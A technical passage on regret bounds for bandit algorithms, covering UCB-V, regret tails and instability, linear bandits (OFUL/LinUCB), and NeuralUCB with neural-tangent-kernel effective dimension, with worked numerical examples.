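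UCB-V, another variance-based rule, does have a proven regret bound, which *Only Pay for What Is Uncertain* (2023) gives as order Σ(σᵢ²/Δᵢ + b) · ln T, where σᵢ² is the variance of arm i and b is the largest possible absolute reward. To allow for errors in the estimated variance, UCB-V adds a term of 3 ln t / n to the width. This term does not vanish for a bad arm, because its play count n grows only like ln t, and Garivier and Cappé found that UCB-V performed disappointingly over 20,000 rounds. However, *PAC-Bayesian aggregation and multi-armed bandits* (2010) reports that if exploration is reduced too far, the regret of UCB-V grows at least as fast as a power of T for some reward distributions.

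### When the gaps are small

Better constants do not help much if the gap is tiny. For two arms with a gap of 1/√T, the UCB1 theorem gives a bound of about 8√T · ln T, but a learner that always plays the worse arm loses only √T. The theorem improves on this trivial limit only when the gap exceeds about √(8 ln T / T), or 0.0105 for a million rounds.

We can combine the two limits into a bound that holds for all gaps. Choose a threshold Δ₀. Arms with gaps up to Δ₀ cost at most Δ₀ per play, so together they add at most Δ₀T to the regret. Each arm with a larger gap adds at most 8 ln T / Δ₀ + 4.29, by the theorem. With K arms,

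R(T) ≤ Δ₀T + 8K ln T / Δ₀ + 4.29K.

The first term grows with Δ₀ and the second shrinks. They are equal at Δ₀ = √(8K ln T / T), which gives

R(T) ≤ 5.7 · √(KT ln T) + 4.3K.

UCB1's worst-case regret bound, of order √(KT ln T), is larger than the general worst-case lower bound of order √(KT) by a factor of √(ln T). Han and colleagues show that UCB1 can incur this extra factor. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ and a confidence width of σ√(2 ln T / n) after n plays of an arm, its regret at the least favourable gaps is at least about 0.35σ√(KT ln T). The MOSS algorithm avoids the factor by using a logarithm that shrinks as the arm's own play count grows.

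Their analysis also shows that Lai and Robbins' formula is a good approximation to the regret of this version of UCB1 only when all positive gaps are well above σ√(K ln T / T). As the gaps shrink below that, the formula's value grows while the actual regret falls.

### How much the regret varies between runs

All these bounds are on expected regret, and the regret of a single run can be quite different. *The Typical Behavior of Bandit Algorithms* (Fan and Glynn, 2022) studies a UCB rule designed for Gaussian rewards of known variance. As T grows, the rule's regret in typical runs approaches a normal distribution whose mean and variance both grow like ln T. For a gap of 0.1, a reward variance of 1/4 and 100,000 rounds, their formula gives a mean of 58 and a standard deviation of 24.

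A few runs are far worse than this. Fan and Glynn's earlier paper, *The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms* (2021), considers algorithms that attain Lai and Robbins' constant. For Gaussian and many other continuous rewards, the probability that their regret exceeds x is roughly 1/x, even when x is a sizeable fraction of T. The expected regret is still logarithmic, but the expected square of the regret grows at least roughly as fast as T.

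These failures usually begin with bad luck on the best arm. Suppose KL-UCB with c = 0 plays two arms with expected rewards 0.9 and 0.8, and the better arm gives 0 on its first k trials. Its index then stays below 0.8 until round 5ᵏ, so the learner is unlikely to try it again before then. Four zeros in a row have a 1 in 10,000 chance and keep the learner from trying the arm until about round 625. Each further zero makes the run ten times less likely and the wait five times as long. The probability of a wait longer than x rounds therefore falls roughly like x^(−1.43), since ln 10 / ln 5 is 1.43. Fan and Glynn's theorem for KL-UCB gives the same exponent. Overrating a bad arm rarely causes such long failures.

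Part of UCB1's large constant therefore protects against such runs. Fan and Glynn show that multiplying the exploration term by 1 + b reduces the probability that regret exceeds x from about 1/x to about x^(−(1+b)) or less. For Gaussian rewards with variance 1/4, UCB1 has four times the exploration of an optimized rule, so this probability falls at least about as fast as x⁻⁴. *Regret Tail Characterization of Optimal Bandit Algorithms with Generic Rewards* (Panda and Agrawal, 2026) extends the upper bounds on these probabilities to much broader classes of rewards, including all bounded ones. When rewards take finitely many values, its upper bound matches the known lower bound exactly.

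The number of times an algorithm plays each arm can vary widely between runs even when the regret does not. In *Bandit Allocational Instability*, Chen and Lu (2026) simulated Thompson sampling on two identical arms that each give a reward of 1 with probability 0.5. Across 20,000 runs of 5,000 rounds, the first arm's share of the plays ranged from almost none to almost all. The regret is zero in every run because neither arm is better, but the variation still matters to a content creator whose traffic depends on the algorithm, or to a statistician who wants to analyse the data afterwards.

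Chen and Lu define instability as the largest standard deviation of any arm's play count. They prove that for any algorithm with sublinear worst-case regret, the product of worst-case regret and worst-case instability is at least of order T^(3/2). An algorithm with regret of order √T must therefore have instability of order T, the largest possible.

T rounds are too few to distinguish a gap of zero from one of about 1/√T. A symmetric algorithm plays two identical arms equally often on average, but once the gap reaches a few times 1/√T, it must play the worse arm much less often to keep regret low. Since the two cases can produce similar data, the algorithm must sometimes favour one of two identical arms just as strongly.

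Heavy regret tails are much easier to fix than instability. They arise when one arm is clearly better, and increasing exploration by a constant factor makes them lighter. Instability is greatest when the arms are almost equal, and reducing it requires a proportional increase in worst-case regret. In *Toward the Optimal Regret–Instability Trade-off in Multi-Armed Bandits*, Wang, Ye and Zhong (2026) prove the same lower bound on the product of regret and instability at every finite T, provided the worst-case regret is below a fixed fraction of T. They also give an algorithm whose product is within a factor of order ln K of that bound. With two arms, UCB1 has worst-case regret of order √(T ln T), so the trade-off implies that its instability is at least of order T/√(ln T).

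## Linear reward models: where √T enters and how a gap removes it

UCB1 cannot use what it learns about one arm or context to predict the rewards of another. The simplest reward model that makes this possible is a linear one. It describes each combination of a context x and an arm a by a list of d numbers, the feature vector φ(x, a), and assumes that the expected reward is a weighted sum of them:

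f⋆(x, a) = θ⋆ · φ(x, a)

The learner knows the features but not the weights θ⋆. On a news website, the features might describe the reader's age, the article's topic and combinations of the two. Each click or non-click then improves the learner's estimate of the weights, which improves its predictions for other readers and articles with similar features.

*A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2010) tested this idea on a log of more than 33 million events from Yahoo's front page. Its algorithm, LinUCB, earned 12.5 percent more clicks than a standard bandit algorithm that ignored the context. The regret proof below follows *Improved Algorithms for Linear Stochastic Bandits* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári, 2011), which calls its version of the algorithm OFUL, for "optimism in the face of uncertainty" with linear rewards.

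### Ridge regression and its confidence ellipsoid

Write φₛ for the features of the arm played in round s and yₛ for the reward. After t rounds, the learner chooses the weights θ̂ that minimize

Σ (yₛ − θ · φₛ)² + |θ|²

This is ridge regression, or least squares with a penalty on the length of θ. The penalty ensures a unique solution even when there are fewer observations than features. The solution is

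θ̂ = V⁻¹ Σ yₛφₛ, with V = I + Σ φₛφₛᵀ,

where I is the identity matrix. The d × d matrix V records how much data the learner has in each direction of the feature space. For a direction u of length 1, the number uᵀVu is 1 plus the sum of the squares (u · φₛ)².

The confidence width at a feature vector φ is √β · w(φ), where

w(φ) = √(φᵀV⁻¹φ)

and β is the same for all arms. The quantity 1/w² takes over the role of the play count n in UCB1. Suppose that there are two features, and that the learner has 99 observations with features (1, 0) and 24 with features (0, 1). V is then diagonal with entries 100 and 25. For a new arm with features (0.6, 0.8), w² is 0.36/100 + 0.64/25 = 0.0292. An arm whose features have length 1 would reach the same value after about 33 plays of its own if the learner had no other data, so the learner already knows a good deal about an arm it has never played.

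The factor β comes from

√β = R · √(2 ln(1/δ) + ln det V) + S

Here δ is the permitted probability of error, R measures the size of the noise (1/2 is enough for rewards between 0 and 1), and S is an upper bound on the length of θ⋆. The learner needs S because the ridge penalty pulls the estimate toward zero. The weight vectors θ with (θ − θ̂)ᵀV(θ − θ̂) ≤ β form an ellipsoid around θ̂ that is narrow in directions with a lot of data. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − δ, the ellipsoid contains θ⋆ in every round. This guarantee requires realizability, which here means the true rewards are linear in the features.

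Proving this is harder than for UCB1, where we could imagine each arm's rewards written in a list beforehand and add up the error probabilities over all play counts. In the linear model, the learner's choices can produce infinitely many sequences of feature vectors. The interval that Li and colleagues used assumes that the rewards are independent given the features, which is false when the learner picks arms based on earlier rewards. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues list Li and colleagues among several researchers who overlooked this problem.

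Their own proof works like an argument about gambling. Let ηₛ be the noise in round s and let Z be the sum of the vectors ηₛφₛ, which is the source of the error in θ̂. For a fixed vector v, consider

M = exp(v · Z / R − ½ Σ (v · φₛ)²)

M starts at 1. The learner chooses φₛ before it sees ηₛ, so the expected value of M cannot rise from one round to the next, whatever strategy the learner follows. M therefore behaves like the fortune of a gambler who never gets a favourable bet, and the probability that it ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ.

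We do not know in advance which direction will have a large error, so the proof averages M over vectors v drawn from a normal distribution. The average is exp(ZᵀV⁻¹Z / (2R²)) / √(det V), and the same rule applies to it. While this average is below 1/δ, ZᵀV⁻¹Z is less than R²(2 ln(1/δ) + ln det V), which gives the first term of √β. The bound holds for all rounds at once, without a union bound over time.

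### The optimistic rule

In each round, OFUL searches through all available arms and all weight vectors in the ellipsoid for the pair with the highest predicted reward, and plays that arm. For any one arm, the highest prediction within the ellipsoid has a simple formula. OFUL therefore plays the arm with the largest value of

θ̂ · φ(x, a) + √β · w(φ(x, a))

The LinUCB index has the same form. The original LinUCB multiplies w by a constant that the user sets, and its simplest version fits separate weights for each article.

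The index is easy to compute for a short list of arms, but the search can be very slow when the arms form a large or continuous set. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues therefore also analyse a version that repeats the search over the ellipsoid only when det V has grown by a fixed factor. This version searches on the order of log T times in T rounds, and its regret bound is larger by little more than a constant factor. In an experiment with two features, it had similar regret and needed about 1/350 of the computation.

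The K-armed bandit is the special case in which arm a's feature vector has a 1 in position a and zeros elsewhere, so d = K and θ⋆ lists the expected rewards. V is diagonal with entries Nₐ + 1, where Nₐ is the number of plays of arm a. The estimate for arm a is its total reward divided by Nₐ + 1, which is slightly closer to zero than the usual average, and w is 1/√(Nₐ + 1). Foster and Rakhlin point out that with these one-hot features, the width shrinks with the play count as it does in UCB1.

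But the factor in front is larger than in UCB1. With one-hot features, ln det V is the sum of ln(Nₐ + 1) over all arms and can reach K · ln(1 + T/K), whereas UCB1's width contains only 2 ln t. The ellipsoid must bound the errors of all K estimates jointly, while UCB1 needs a valid interval for each arm separately.

For the K-armed problem, Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues also apply their inequality to one arm at a time. The resulting width depends on the arm's own play count and on δ, but not on the round. With probability at least 1 − δ, the regret is then at most

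Σ (3Δᵢ + (16/Δᵢ) · ln(2K/(Δᵢδ))),

summed over the arms with a positive gap, however long the game lasts. This does not contradict Lai and Robbins' lower bound, which concerns expected regret. To keep the expected regret logarithmic, δ has to be around 1/T, which brings back the factor ln T.

### From widths to √T

Let rₜ be the regret in round t, meaning the expected reward of the best arm for that context minus that of the arm played. If the ellipsoid contains θ⋆, the arm played is at most two widths worse than the best arm, for the same reason as in the UCB1 proof. Writing wₜ for the value of w at the features of the arm played, we get

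rₜ ≤ 2√β · wₜ

The UCB1 proof then counts the plays of each arm. This count is of little use with features, because there may be a million arms and the learner may play each at most once. The proof for linear rewards has to add up the widths over the rounds instead.

The tool for this is the elliptical potential lemma. If no feature vector is longer than 1, then

Σ wₜ² ≤ 2 ln det V ≤ 2d · ln(1 + T/d),

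where V now includes all T rounds.

An ellipsoid with shape V and a fixed radius has volume proportional to 1/√(det V), and an observation in a direction where w is large shrinks this volume a lot. Each round multiplies det V by 1 + wₜ², so after T rounds ln det V is the sum of the terms ln(1 + wₜ²). Since each wₜ is at most 1, wₜ² is at most 2 ln(1 + wₜ²), which gives the first inequality.

It remains to bound det V. The eigenvalues of V initially sum to d, and each observation adds at most 1, so after T observations they sum to at most d + T. The determinant is the product of the d eigenvalues, which for a given sum is largest when they are all equal. Each is then at most 1 + T/d, so det V is at most (1 + T/d)ᵈ.

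Li and colleagues mention a Bayesian interpretation that helps explain the lemma. If the learner's uncertainty about θ⋆ follows a normal distribution with covariance V⁻¹, then one observation reduces the entropy of that distribution by ½ ln(1 + wₜ²). The learner therefore gains a lot of information when the chosen arm's interval is wide, but there is only a limited amount to gain about d weights.

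With a single feature that always equals 1, V is k before the k-th round, so the squared widths are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and their sum grows like ln T. *Online Least Squares Estimation with Self-Normalized Processes* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári, 2011), an earlier version of the OFUL paper, obtains the same harmonic sum for a single arm that the learner plays only in some rounds. For ten features and a million rounds, the lemma limits the sum of the squared widths to about 230.

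Combining the lemma with the bound on rₜ gives

Σ rₜ² ≤ 8β · d · ln(1 + T/d)

Since β is of order d ln T, the squared regrets add up to order d² ln² T. This is already polylogarithmic, but we want the sum of the regrets, not of their squares. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality relates the two: the sum of T numbers is at most √T times the square root of the sum of their squares. Hence

R(T) ≤ √(T · Σ rₜ²) ≤ √(8β · d · T · ln(1 + T/d)),

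which is of order d√T · ln T. Here R(T) is the sum of the rₜ in a single run, and the bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ. Setting δ = 1/T turns it into a bound of the same order on the expected regret.

This bound does not depend on the number of arms or contexts. The dependence on d can be improved when each round has only K arms. In *Contextual Bandits with Linear Payoff Functions*, Chu, Li and colleagues (2011) prove an upper bound of order √(Td), up to logarithms of K, T and 1/δ. They also prove a lower bound of order √(Td), so no algorithm can avoid √T regret on every linear problem.

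### What a gap changes

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality is exact only if all the rₜ are equal. The √T bound therefore allows for a learner that makes a small mistake in every round. With d = 10, T = 100 million and all constants dropped, the squared regrets add up to d² ln² T, or about 34,000. If they are equal in every round, the regret is 0.018 per round and 1.84 million in total.

Now suppose that every wrong choice has a regret of at least Δ = 0.1. Each rₜ is then either zero or at least 0.1, so no round can have a regret of 0.018. Each wrong choice adds at least 0.1² = 0.01 to the sum of squared regrets. That sum is at most 34,000, so at most 3.4 million of the 100 million rounds can have a wrong choice.

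In general, rₜ is either 0 or at least Δ, and in both cases

rₜ ≤ rₜ²/Δ

We can therefore add up the squared regrets directly, without the Cauchy–Schwarz step:

R(T) ≤ (1/Δ) · Σ rₜ² ≤ 8β · d · ln(1 + T/d) / Δ

This bound is of order d² ln² T / Δ. In the example, it gives about 340,000 instead of 1.84 million. The algorithm is the same in both cases, and running it does not require knowing whether there is a gap.

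The bound is polylogarithmic because it contains the square of ln T. One factor of ln T comes from β, since the ellipsoid must be large enough to contain θ⋆ in all directions in every round. The other comes from the elliptical potential lemma, which bounds the sum of the squared widths over all rounds, including those in which the learner plays the best arm without regret. The UCB1 proof has a single ln T because it counts only the plays of worse arms.

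If the same arm with the same features is best in every round, we can tighten the bound. Once the learner plays that arm almost all the time, V keeps growing quickly in only one direction. The other d − 1 directions gain data only from the few wrong choices. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues use this to improve the bound to order (ln T + d ln ln T)² / Δ for a fixed δ. The ln² T term remains but is no longer multiplied by d². The argument does not cover contextual problems in which the best arm changes from round to round.

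The table compares the two general bounds for d = 10 and Δ = 0.1, again with constants dropped. The last column shows the regret of a learner that always chooses wrongly and loses exactly 0.1 per round.

| Rounds T | d√T · ln T | d² ln² T / Δ | Always wrong (0.1·T) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 36,000 | 133,000 | 10,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 138,000 | 191,000 | 100,000 |
| 10,000,000 | 510,000 | 260,000 | 1,000,000 |
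| 1,000,000,000 | 6,550,000 | 429,000 | 100,000,000 |

The gap-dependent bound is smaller once √T exceeds d ln T / Δ, after about 2.1 million rounds. With the constants from the derivation above, rewards between 0 and 1, S = 1 and δ = 0.01, it is smaller only after about 5 million rounds.

The last column also meets the other two at 2.1 million rounds, because d√T · ln T is the geometric mean of ΔT and d² ln² T / Δ. It always lies between them, so if every wrong choice adds exactly Δ to the regret, the √T bound is never the smallest of the three. The √T bound is useful when some wrong choices add much more than Δ, or when the gap is tiny or zero.

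The linear model gives a lower regret bound than UCB1 when there are many arms. In the earlier example with 1,000 arms, the UCB1 bound is about 1.29 million after 10 million rounds. If ten known features describe the rewards exactly, the gap-dependent bound for the linear model, with the same constants as above, is about 550,000.

### Why the gap must hold in every context

The inequality rₜ ≤ rₜ²/Δ has to hold in every round, so Δ must be the smallest gap between the best and second-best arms in any context that occurs. A positive Δ always exists in a K-armed bandit, and in a contextual problem with finitely many contexts and arms, provided no arms tie for best in any context.

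With continuous contexts, the gap usually disappears. Suppose the advantage of treatment A over treatment B rises gradually from negative to positive as the value on some blood test increases. For patients near the crossing point, the treatments are almost equally good. If the advantage is spread evenly between −1 and 1 across patients, the smallest gap among T patients is typically about 1/T. The bound is then d² ln² T · T, which is larger than the number of rounds.

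This is too pessimistic, since a wrong choice for a patient near the crossing point adds almost nothing to the regret. As in the worst-case bound for UCB1, we can set a threshold Δ₀. About Δ₀T patients have a gap below Δ₀, and together they add at most about Δ₀²T to the regret. The others add at most order d² ln² T / Δ₀. The best choice of Δ₀ gives a total of order (d ln T)^(4/3) · T^(1/3), which is better than √T but not logarithmic.

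The gap can also be missing when there is no context. If the arms are all the points on a circle, there are arms near the best one whose expected reward is lower by an arbitrarily small amount. Dani, Hayes and Kakade (2008), in *Stochastic Linear Optimization Under Bandit Feedback*, prove that the optimal regret in general is of order √T up to logarithmic factors. Polylogarithmic regret is possible when the arms form a polytope, a shape with flat sides and corners. A linear function reaches its maximum over a polytope at a corner, and there are finitely many corners, so the best corner has a positive gap over the others unless there is a tie.

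Regret can also grow more slowly than √T without a gap. *Bandits roaming Hilbert space* (Lumbreras Zarapico, 2025) studies arms on a sphere, where the noise variance shrinks to zero as the chosen arm approaches the unknown vector θ⋆. This happens when a physicist repeatedly measures copies of an unknown pure quantum state and tries to disturb them as little as possible. The algorithm gives more weight in the regression to observations near the best arm, because they are much more precise. Its regret is polylogarithmic even though some arms are arbitrarily close to the best one.

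## NeuralUCB

The linear bounds hold only if the expected rewards are exactly linear in the supplied features. A neural network can compute its own features from raw inputs. Earlier methods such as NeuralLinear trained a network and then ran a linear bandit algorithm on the outputs of its last hidden layer. They did well in experiments but had no regret bounds. Zhou, Li and Gu (2020) introduced NeuralUCB in *Neural Contextual Bandits with UCB-based Exploration*. To their knowledge, it was the first neural bandit algorithm with a near-optimal regret bound. The bound is of order √T, multiplied by a quantity that can also grow with T.

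### The index and the retraining step

In each round, the learner sees K arms. A vector x of d numbers describes each arm in its context, and the arm's expected reward is h(x), where h is an unknown function with values between 0 and 1. A network with weights θ predicts this reward as f(x; θ). NeuralUCB plays the arm with the largest value of

f(x; θ) + γ · √(gᵀZ⁻¹g / m)

Here m is the network's width, the number of neurons in each hidden layer, and g is the gradient of the prediction f(x; θ), which lists how fast the prediction changes with each weight. For example, a network with one hidden neuron could compute w₂ · max(w₁x, 0). With w₁ = 2, w₂ = 3 and x = 1, the prediction is 6 and the gradient is (3, 2), so raising w₁ by 0.01 raises the prediction by 0.03.

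The index has the same form as the one for linear rewards, with g/√m in place of the features φ and Z in place of V. A small change v in the weights changes the prediction by about g · v, so near its current weights the network behaves like a linear model whose features are the gradients.

After observing the reward, the learner adds ggᵀ/m to Z, which starts as λ times the identity matrix. It then retrains the network on all past rounds. Training starts again from the original random weights θ₀ each time and takes J steps of gradient descent on

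½ Σ (f(xₛ; θ) − rₛ)² + ½ mλ|θ − θ₀|²,

where rₛ is the reward in round s. This is the ridge regression objective with a network in place of the linear function, and the penalty pulls the weights toward θ₀ instead of toward zero. Zhou and colleagues set up the initial weights in mirrored pairs that cancel out, so the untrained network predicts exactly zero for every arm.

The factor γ corresponds to √β in the linear model. Apart from corrections for the network's finite width and for incomplete training, it is

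ν · √(ln(det Z / det λI) + 2 ln(1/δ)) + √λ · S,

where ν measures the noise and S is again an upper bound on the length of a weight vector.

The paper also describes a simpler variant, NeuralUCB₀, which never trains the full network. It computes the gradients at θ₀ once and uses them as fixed features for ridge regression, which makes it LinUCB with random features. The regret proof for NeuralUCB works by showing that a sufficiently wide network behaves almost like this variant.

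### The neural tangent kernel

Suppose the learner takes a small training step that raises the prediction at x. The step moves the weights in the direction of the gradient at x, so the prediction at another input x′ changes in proportion to the dot product of the gradients at x and x′.

In a small network, the dot product depends on the random initial weights and changes during training. Both effects vanish as the network gets wider. The dot product sums contributions from so many neurons that the randomness averages out, and each weight moves so little that the gradients stay almost constant. The dot product divided by m converges to a fixed function of the two inputs, which Jacot and colleagues named the neural tangent kernel (NTK) in 2018.

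Salgia, Vakili and Zhao (2022), in *Provably and Practically Efficient Neural Contextual Bandits*, give the formula for a two-layer network with the common ReLU activation, max(z, 0). For inputs of length 1, it depends only on the cosine u of the angle between them. If we rescale it so that every input has a similarity of 1 with itself, the kernel is

k(u) = (2u(π − arccos u) + √(1 − u²)) / (2π)

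Two inputs with a cosine of 0.9 have a similarity of 0.84. At a right angle the similarity is 0.16, and for opposite inputs it is 0.

### Effective dimension

Over T rounds with K arms each, the learner sees TK input vectors. Write H for the TK × TK matrix of their NTK similarities. Zhou and colleagues define the effective dimension as

d̃ = ln det(I + H/λ) / ln(1 + TK/λ)

The determinant comes from the elliptical potential lemma. In the linear model, the logarithm of the determinant is at most about d ln T, so dividing it by a term of order ln T gives a number that works like a dimension.

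With λ = 1 and two inputs whose similarity is 0.84, the matrix I + H has 2 on the diagonal and 0.84 elsewhere. Its determinant is 4 − 0.71 = 3.29, so the effective dimension d̃ is ln 3.29 / ln 3 = 1.09. It would be exactly 1 if the similarity were 1, and 1.26 if the similarity were 0.

The differences become much larger with more inputs. The table again uses λ = 1.

| Number of inputs (TK) | All identical | Ten unrelated groups of identical inputs | All unrelated |
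|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 5.2 | 15 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 7.5 | 753 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 8.3 | 50,172 |

With ten groups, d̃ never exceeds 10, no matter how many observations the learner makes. If the inputs are all unrelated to each other, past observations don't help with the next prediction, and d̃ grows almost in proportion to the number of inputs.

*Finite-Time Analysis of Kernelised Contextual Bandits* (Valko, Korda and colleagues, 2013) introduced effective dimension to bandits, using a somewhat different definition for algorithms with a fixed kernel. If a kernel corresponds to a finite set of features, d̃ is at most the number of features, so the NeuralUCB theorem includes the d√T bound for linear rewards as a special case.

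### The theorem and its proof

Zhou and colleagues assume that the smallest eigenvalue of H, which they call λ₀, is positive. This holds as long as no two inputs are parallel. If the network is wide enough and training takes enough steps, then with probability at least 1 − δ the regret is, up to a constant factor, at most

√(T · A) · (ν√(A + 2 ln(1/δ)) + √λ · S), with A = d̃ · ln(1 + TK/λ).

When S is at most √d̃, this bound is of order d̃√T up to logarithms. With the paper's constants and four arms, rewards between 0 and 1, d̃ = 10, S = λ = 1 and δ = 0.01, the bound falls below T after about 93,000 rounds.

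The proof starts by showing that the reward function is linear in the initial gradients on the inputs that actually occur. We need a vector v such that

g(x; θ₀) · v = h(x)

for each of the TK inputs. This is a system of TK equations with one unknown per weight, and a very wide network has far more weights than there are inputs. Since λ₀ is positive, the gradients are linearly independent, so a solution exists for any rewards whatever. Realizability, which the linear model had to assume, therefore comes for free.

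Some reward functions can be fitted only with a long v. The length of the shortest solution, multiplied by √m, is close to √(hᵀH⁻¹h), where h now stands for the list of all TK expected rewards. Zhou and colleagues require S to be at least √(2hᵀH⁻¹h). For two inputs with a cosine of 0.9 and expected rewards 1 and 0, hᵀH⁻¹h is 3.4. It rises to 15.8 for a cosine of 0.99 and to 213 for a cosine of 0.9999. If both rewards are 1, it is about 1 in all three cases. S must therefore be large when similar inputs have very different expected rewards.

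If h is smooth enough to have a finite norm in the NTK's reproducing kernel Hilbert space, that norm bounds S for every T. *Pure Exploration in Kernel and Neural Bandits* (2021) points out that S can otherwise always be set to √(number of inputs / λ₀), but this grows at least like √T, which would make the regret bound exceed T. The theorem applies to every bounded reward function, but it is informative only when S is small.

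Zhou and colleagues prove that training moves the network's whole weight vector by at most 2√(t/(mλ)) in t rounds. This distance is tiny for a very wide network, so training gives almost the same weights as ridge regression on the network's gradients at initialization. The confidence ellipsoid of Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues then applies, slightly enlarged to cover the approximation errors.

From here the proof follows the linear case. Optimism limits the regret in a round to

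rₜ ≤ 2γ · wₜ + e,

where wₜ is the width at the arm played, capped at 1, and e is an error that shrinks like m^(−1/6), apart from a logarithm. The elliptical potential lemma limits the sum of the squared widths by the logarithm of det Z / det λI.

Z has one row and one column for every weight, so bounding its determinant by the number of weights would make the regret bound useless. But a determinant identity allows us to replace the matrix of products between weights with the matrix of products between inputs:

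det(I + GGᵀ/λ) = det(I + GᵀG/λ)

The columns of G are the initial gradients of all TK inputs, divided by √m. GᵀG is nearly H, so the logarithm of this determinant is at most A + 1, which does not depend on the number of weights. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then turns the sum of squares into a bound of order d̃√T.

### What a gap would add

Zhou and colleagues give no gap-dependent bound, but their lemmas imply one by the same calculation as for linear rewards. If every wrong choice loses at least Δ, then again rₜ ≤ rₜ²/Δ, and squaring the bound on rₜ gives

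R(T) ≤ (1/Δ) · Σ rₜ² ≤ (8/Δ) · Σ γ²wₜ² + (2/Δ) · T · e²

The √T theorem already requires a network wide enough for the errors e to add up to at most a constant over all rounds, so the last term is negligible. The lemma on squared widths limits the remaining sum to order A · (A + S²), if we treat λ, ν and δ as constants. The regret is therefore of order

d̃ · (d̃ + S²) / Δ

up to factors of ln T. It is polylogarithmic if d̃ grows no faster than a power of ln T and S stays bounded.

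*Learning Neural Ranking Models Online from Implicit User Feedback* (Jia and Wang, 2022) proves a related bound for ranking search results. Its algorithm trains a neural ranking model on clicks and explores only among pairs of documents whose order is still uncertain. The paper measures regret by the number of pairs in the wrong order, which differs from the measure used here, and uses the NTK to prove a gap-dependent bound of order log² T.

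With continuous contexts the gap usually disappears, as in the example of the two treatments and the blood test. A gap could remain there only if the best treatment switched abruptly between very similar patients, and S grows as those patients become more alike. So a gap and a bounded S can both hold only if no patients are near the crossing point, for instance because patients fall into clearly separate groups.

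### How fast the effective dimension grows

Zhou and colleagues note that d̃ grows only logarithmically with T in several special cases. *Contextual Rollout Bandits for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) applies the same analysis to language-model training and adds that d̃ can stay bounded when the NTK matrix has a low-dimensional structure. Without such structure, the bound can become useless.

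Deb, Zuo and colleagues (2023), in *Contextual Bandits with Online Neural Regression*, derive this from the assumption that λ₀ is positive. If every eigenvalue of H is at least λ₀, then

d̃ ≥ TK · ln(1 + λ₀/λ) / ln(1 + TK/λ)

For 10,000 rounds, four arms, λ = 1 and λ₀ = 0.1, this makes d̃ at least 360. The product d̃√T is then at least 36,000, although regret cannot exceed 10,000. If λ₀ stays constant as T grows, d̃ is at least of order TK/ln(TK), so the bound grows faster than T.

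Small eigenvalues can make S large, so a small λ₀ does not solve the problem. Deb and colleagues show that the NeuralUCB bound grows at least linearly whenever the vector of expected rewards has a dot product of at least some constant with every eigenvector of H. Large eigenvalues then increase d̃, and small ones increase S.

Deb and colleagues describe these results as a regret of order T, but they prove only that the upper bound in the theorem is of order T. NeuralUCB may still have much lower regret on the same problems.

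In a fixed number of dimensions, λ₀ cannot stay constant, because the inputs must crowd closer together as their number grows. Kassraie and Krause's *Neural Contextual Bandits without Regret* (2021) covers this case using the maximum information gain. This is the log-determinant from the effective dimension, computed for the worst-case set of inputs of a given size instead of the inputs that occur. Some papers include a factor of ½. The name comes from the same Bayesian interpretation as in the linear model.

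For ReLU networks with inputs on a sphere in d dimensions, the best known upper bound on the information gain is of order T^((d−1)/d), up to logarithmic factors. When d is 20, this is T^0.95, so the regret bound for NeuralUCB is of order T^1.45. Salgia and colleagues confirm that the original bound is trivial whenever d is larger than 1, unless the contexts satisfy further conditions.

Kassraie and Krause fix this with another algorithm, SupNeuralUCB, whose regret is of order √(T · information gain). NeuralUCB's bound is larger by the square root of the information gain because γ contains a log-determinant, which keeps the ellipsoid valid even though the learner chooses arms based on earlier rewards. SupNeuralUCB adapts a linear algorithm by Chu and colleagues that groups past rounds so that the inputs chosen within a group do not depend on their rewards. The factor in the confidence width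 then needs no log-determinant.

For 20 dimensions the new bound is of order T^0.975, which is sublinear but still 79 percent of T after 10,000 rounds. The bound on average regret per round falls like T^(−1/40), so halving it takes about a trillion (2⁴⁰) times as many rounds. According to Salgia and colleagues, algorithms of this type also explore too much and do poorly in experiments.

The exponent in the regret bound depends on the activation function. Salgia and colleagues prove that replacing ReLU with its square lowers the exponent from 0.975 to about 0.93 in 20 dimensions, and that the exponent approaches 1/2 as the activation becomes smoother.

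The table compares the three bounds for different growth rates of d̃. It leaves out logarithmic factors and treats S, K and Δ as constants.

| Growth of d̃ | NeuralUCB, d̃√T | NeuralUCB with a gap, d̃²/Δ | SupNeuralUCB, √(d̃T) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ln T | √T | polylogarithmic | √T |
| T^0.25 | T^0.75 | T^0.5 | T^0.625 |
| T^0.5 | T | T | T^0.75 |
| T^0.95 | T^1.45 | T^1.9 | T^0.975 |

A gap improves the growth rate of the NeuralUCB bound only if d̃ grows more slowly than √T. Even then, the bound usually grows as a smaller power of T, not logarithmically. *Instance-Dependent Regret Analysis of Kernelized Bandits* (2022) points out that the information gain depends only on the kernel, so bounds based on it are the same for the easiest and the hardest reward function in a class.

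The trivial bound may be partly due to a weakness in the proof. For bandits with a fixed kernel, *On the Sublinear Regret of GP-UCB* (2023) describes the same difference between a simple optimistic rule and its Sup variant. It then shows that the simple rule has sublinear regret for a common family of kernels if the ridge penalty suits the kernel.

Researchers still use bounds of this type. *Provable Anytime Ensemble Sampling Algorithms in Nonlinear Contextual Bandits* (2025) calls the growth of d̃ a known issue but states its own neural regret bound in terms of d̃. *Action-Centered Causal Bandits for Budget-Constrained Promotion Targeting* (2026) also uses an effective dimension in its bound, defined for differences between pairs of actions. *High-dimensional Nonparametric Contextual Bandit Problem* (2025) finds that kernel bounds become vacuous in high dimensions, with or without the Sup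 construction.

### The width the proof requires

The theorem requires a width that is polynomial in T and several other quantities, without stating the polynomial. The lemma about the trained network requires m to be at least of order

T⁷ · L²¹ · (ln m)³ / λ⁷,

where L is the number of layers. For 10,000 rounds, T⁷ alone is 10²⁸. In the appendix, one of the conditions behind this lemma amounts to about T¹⁰. The last step of the main proof also requires error terms of order T^(8/3) · m^(−1/6) to be small, which takes a width of about T¹⁶, or 10⁶⁴.

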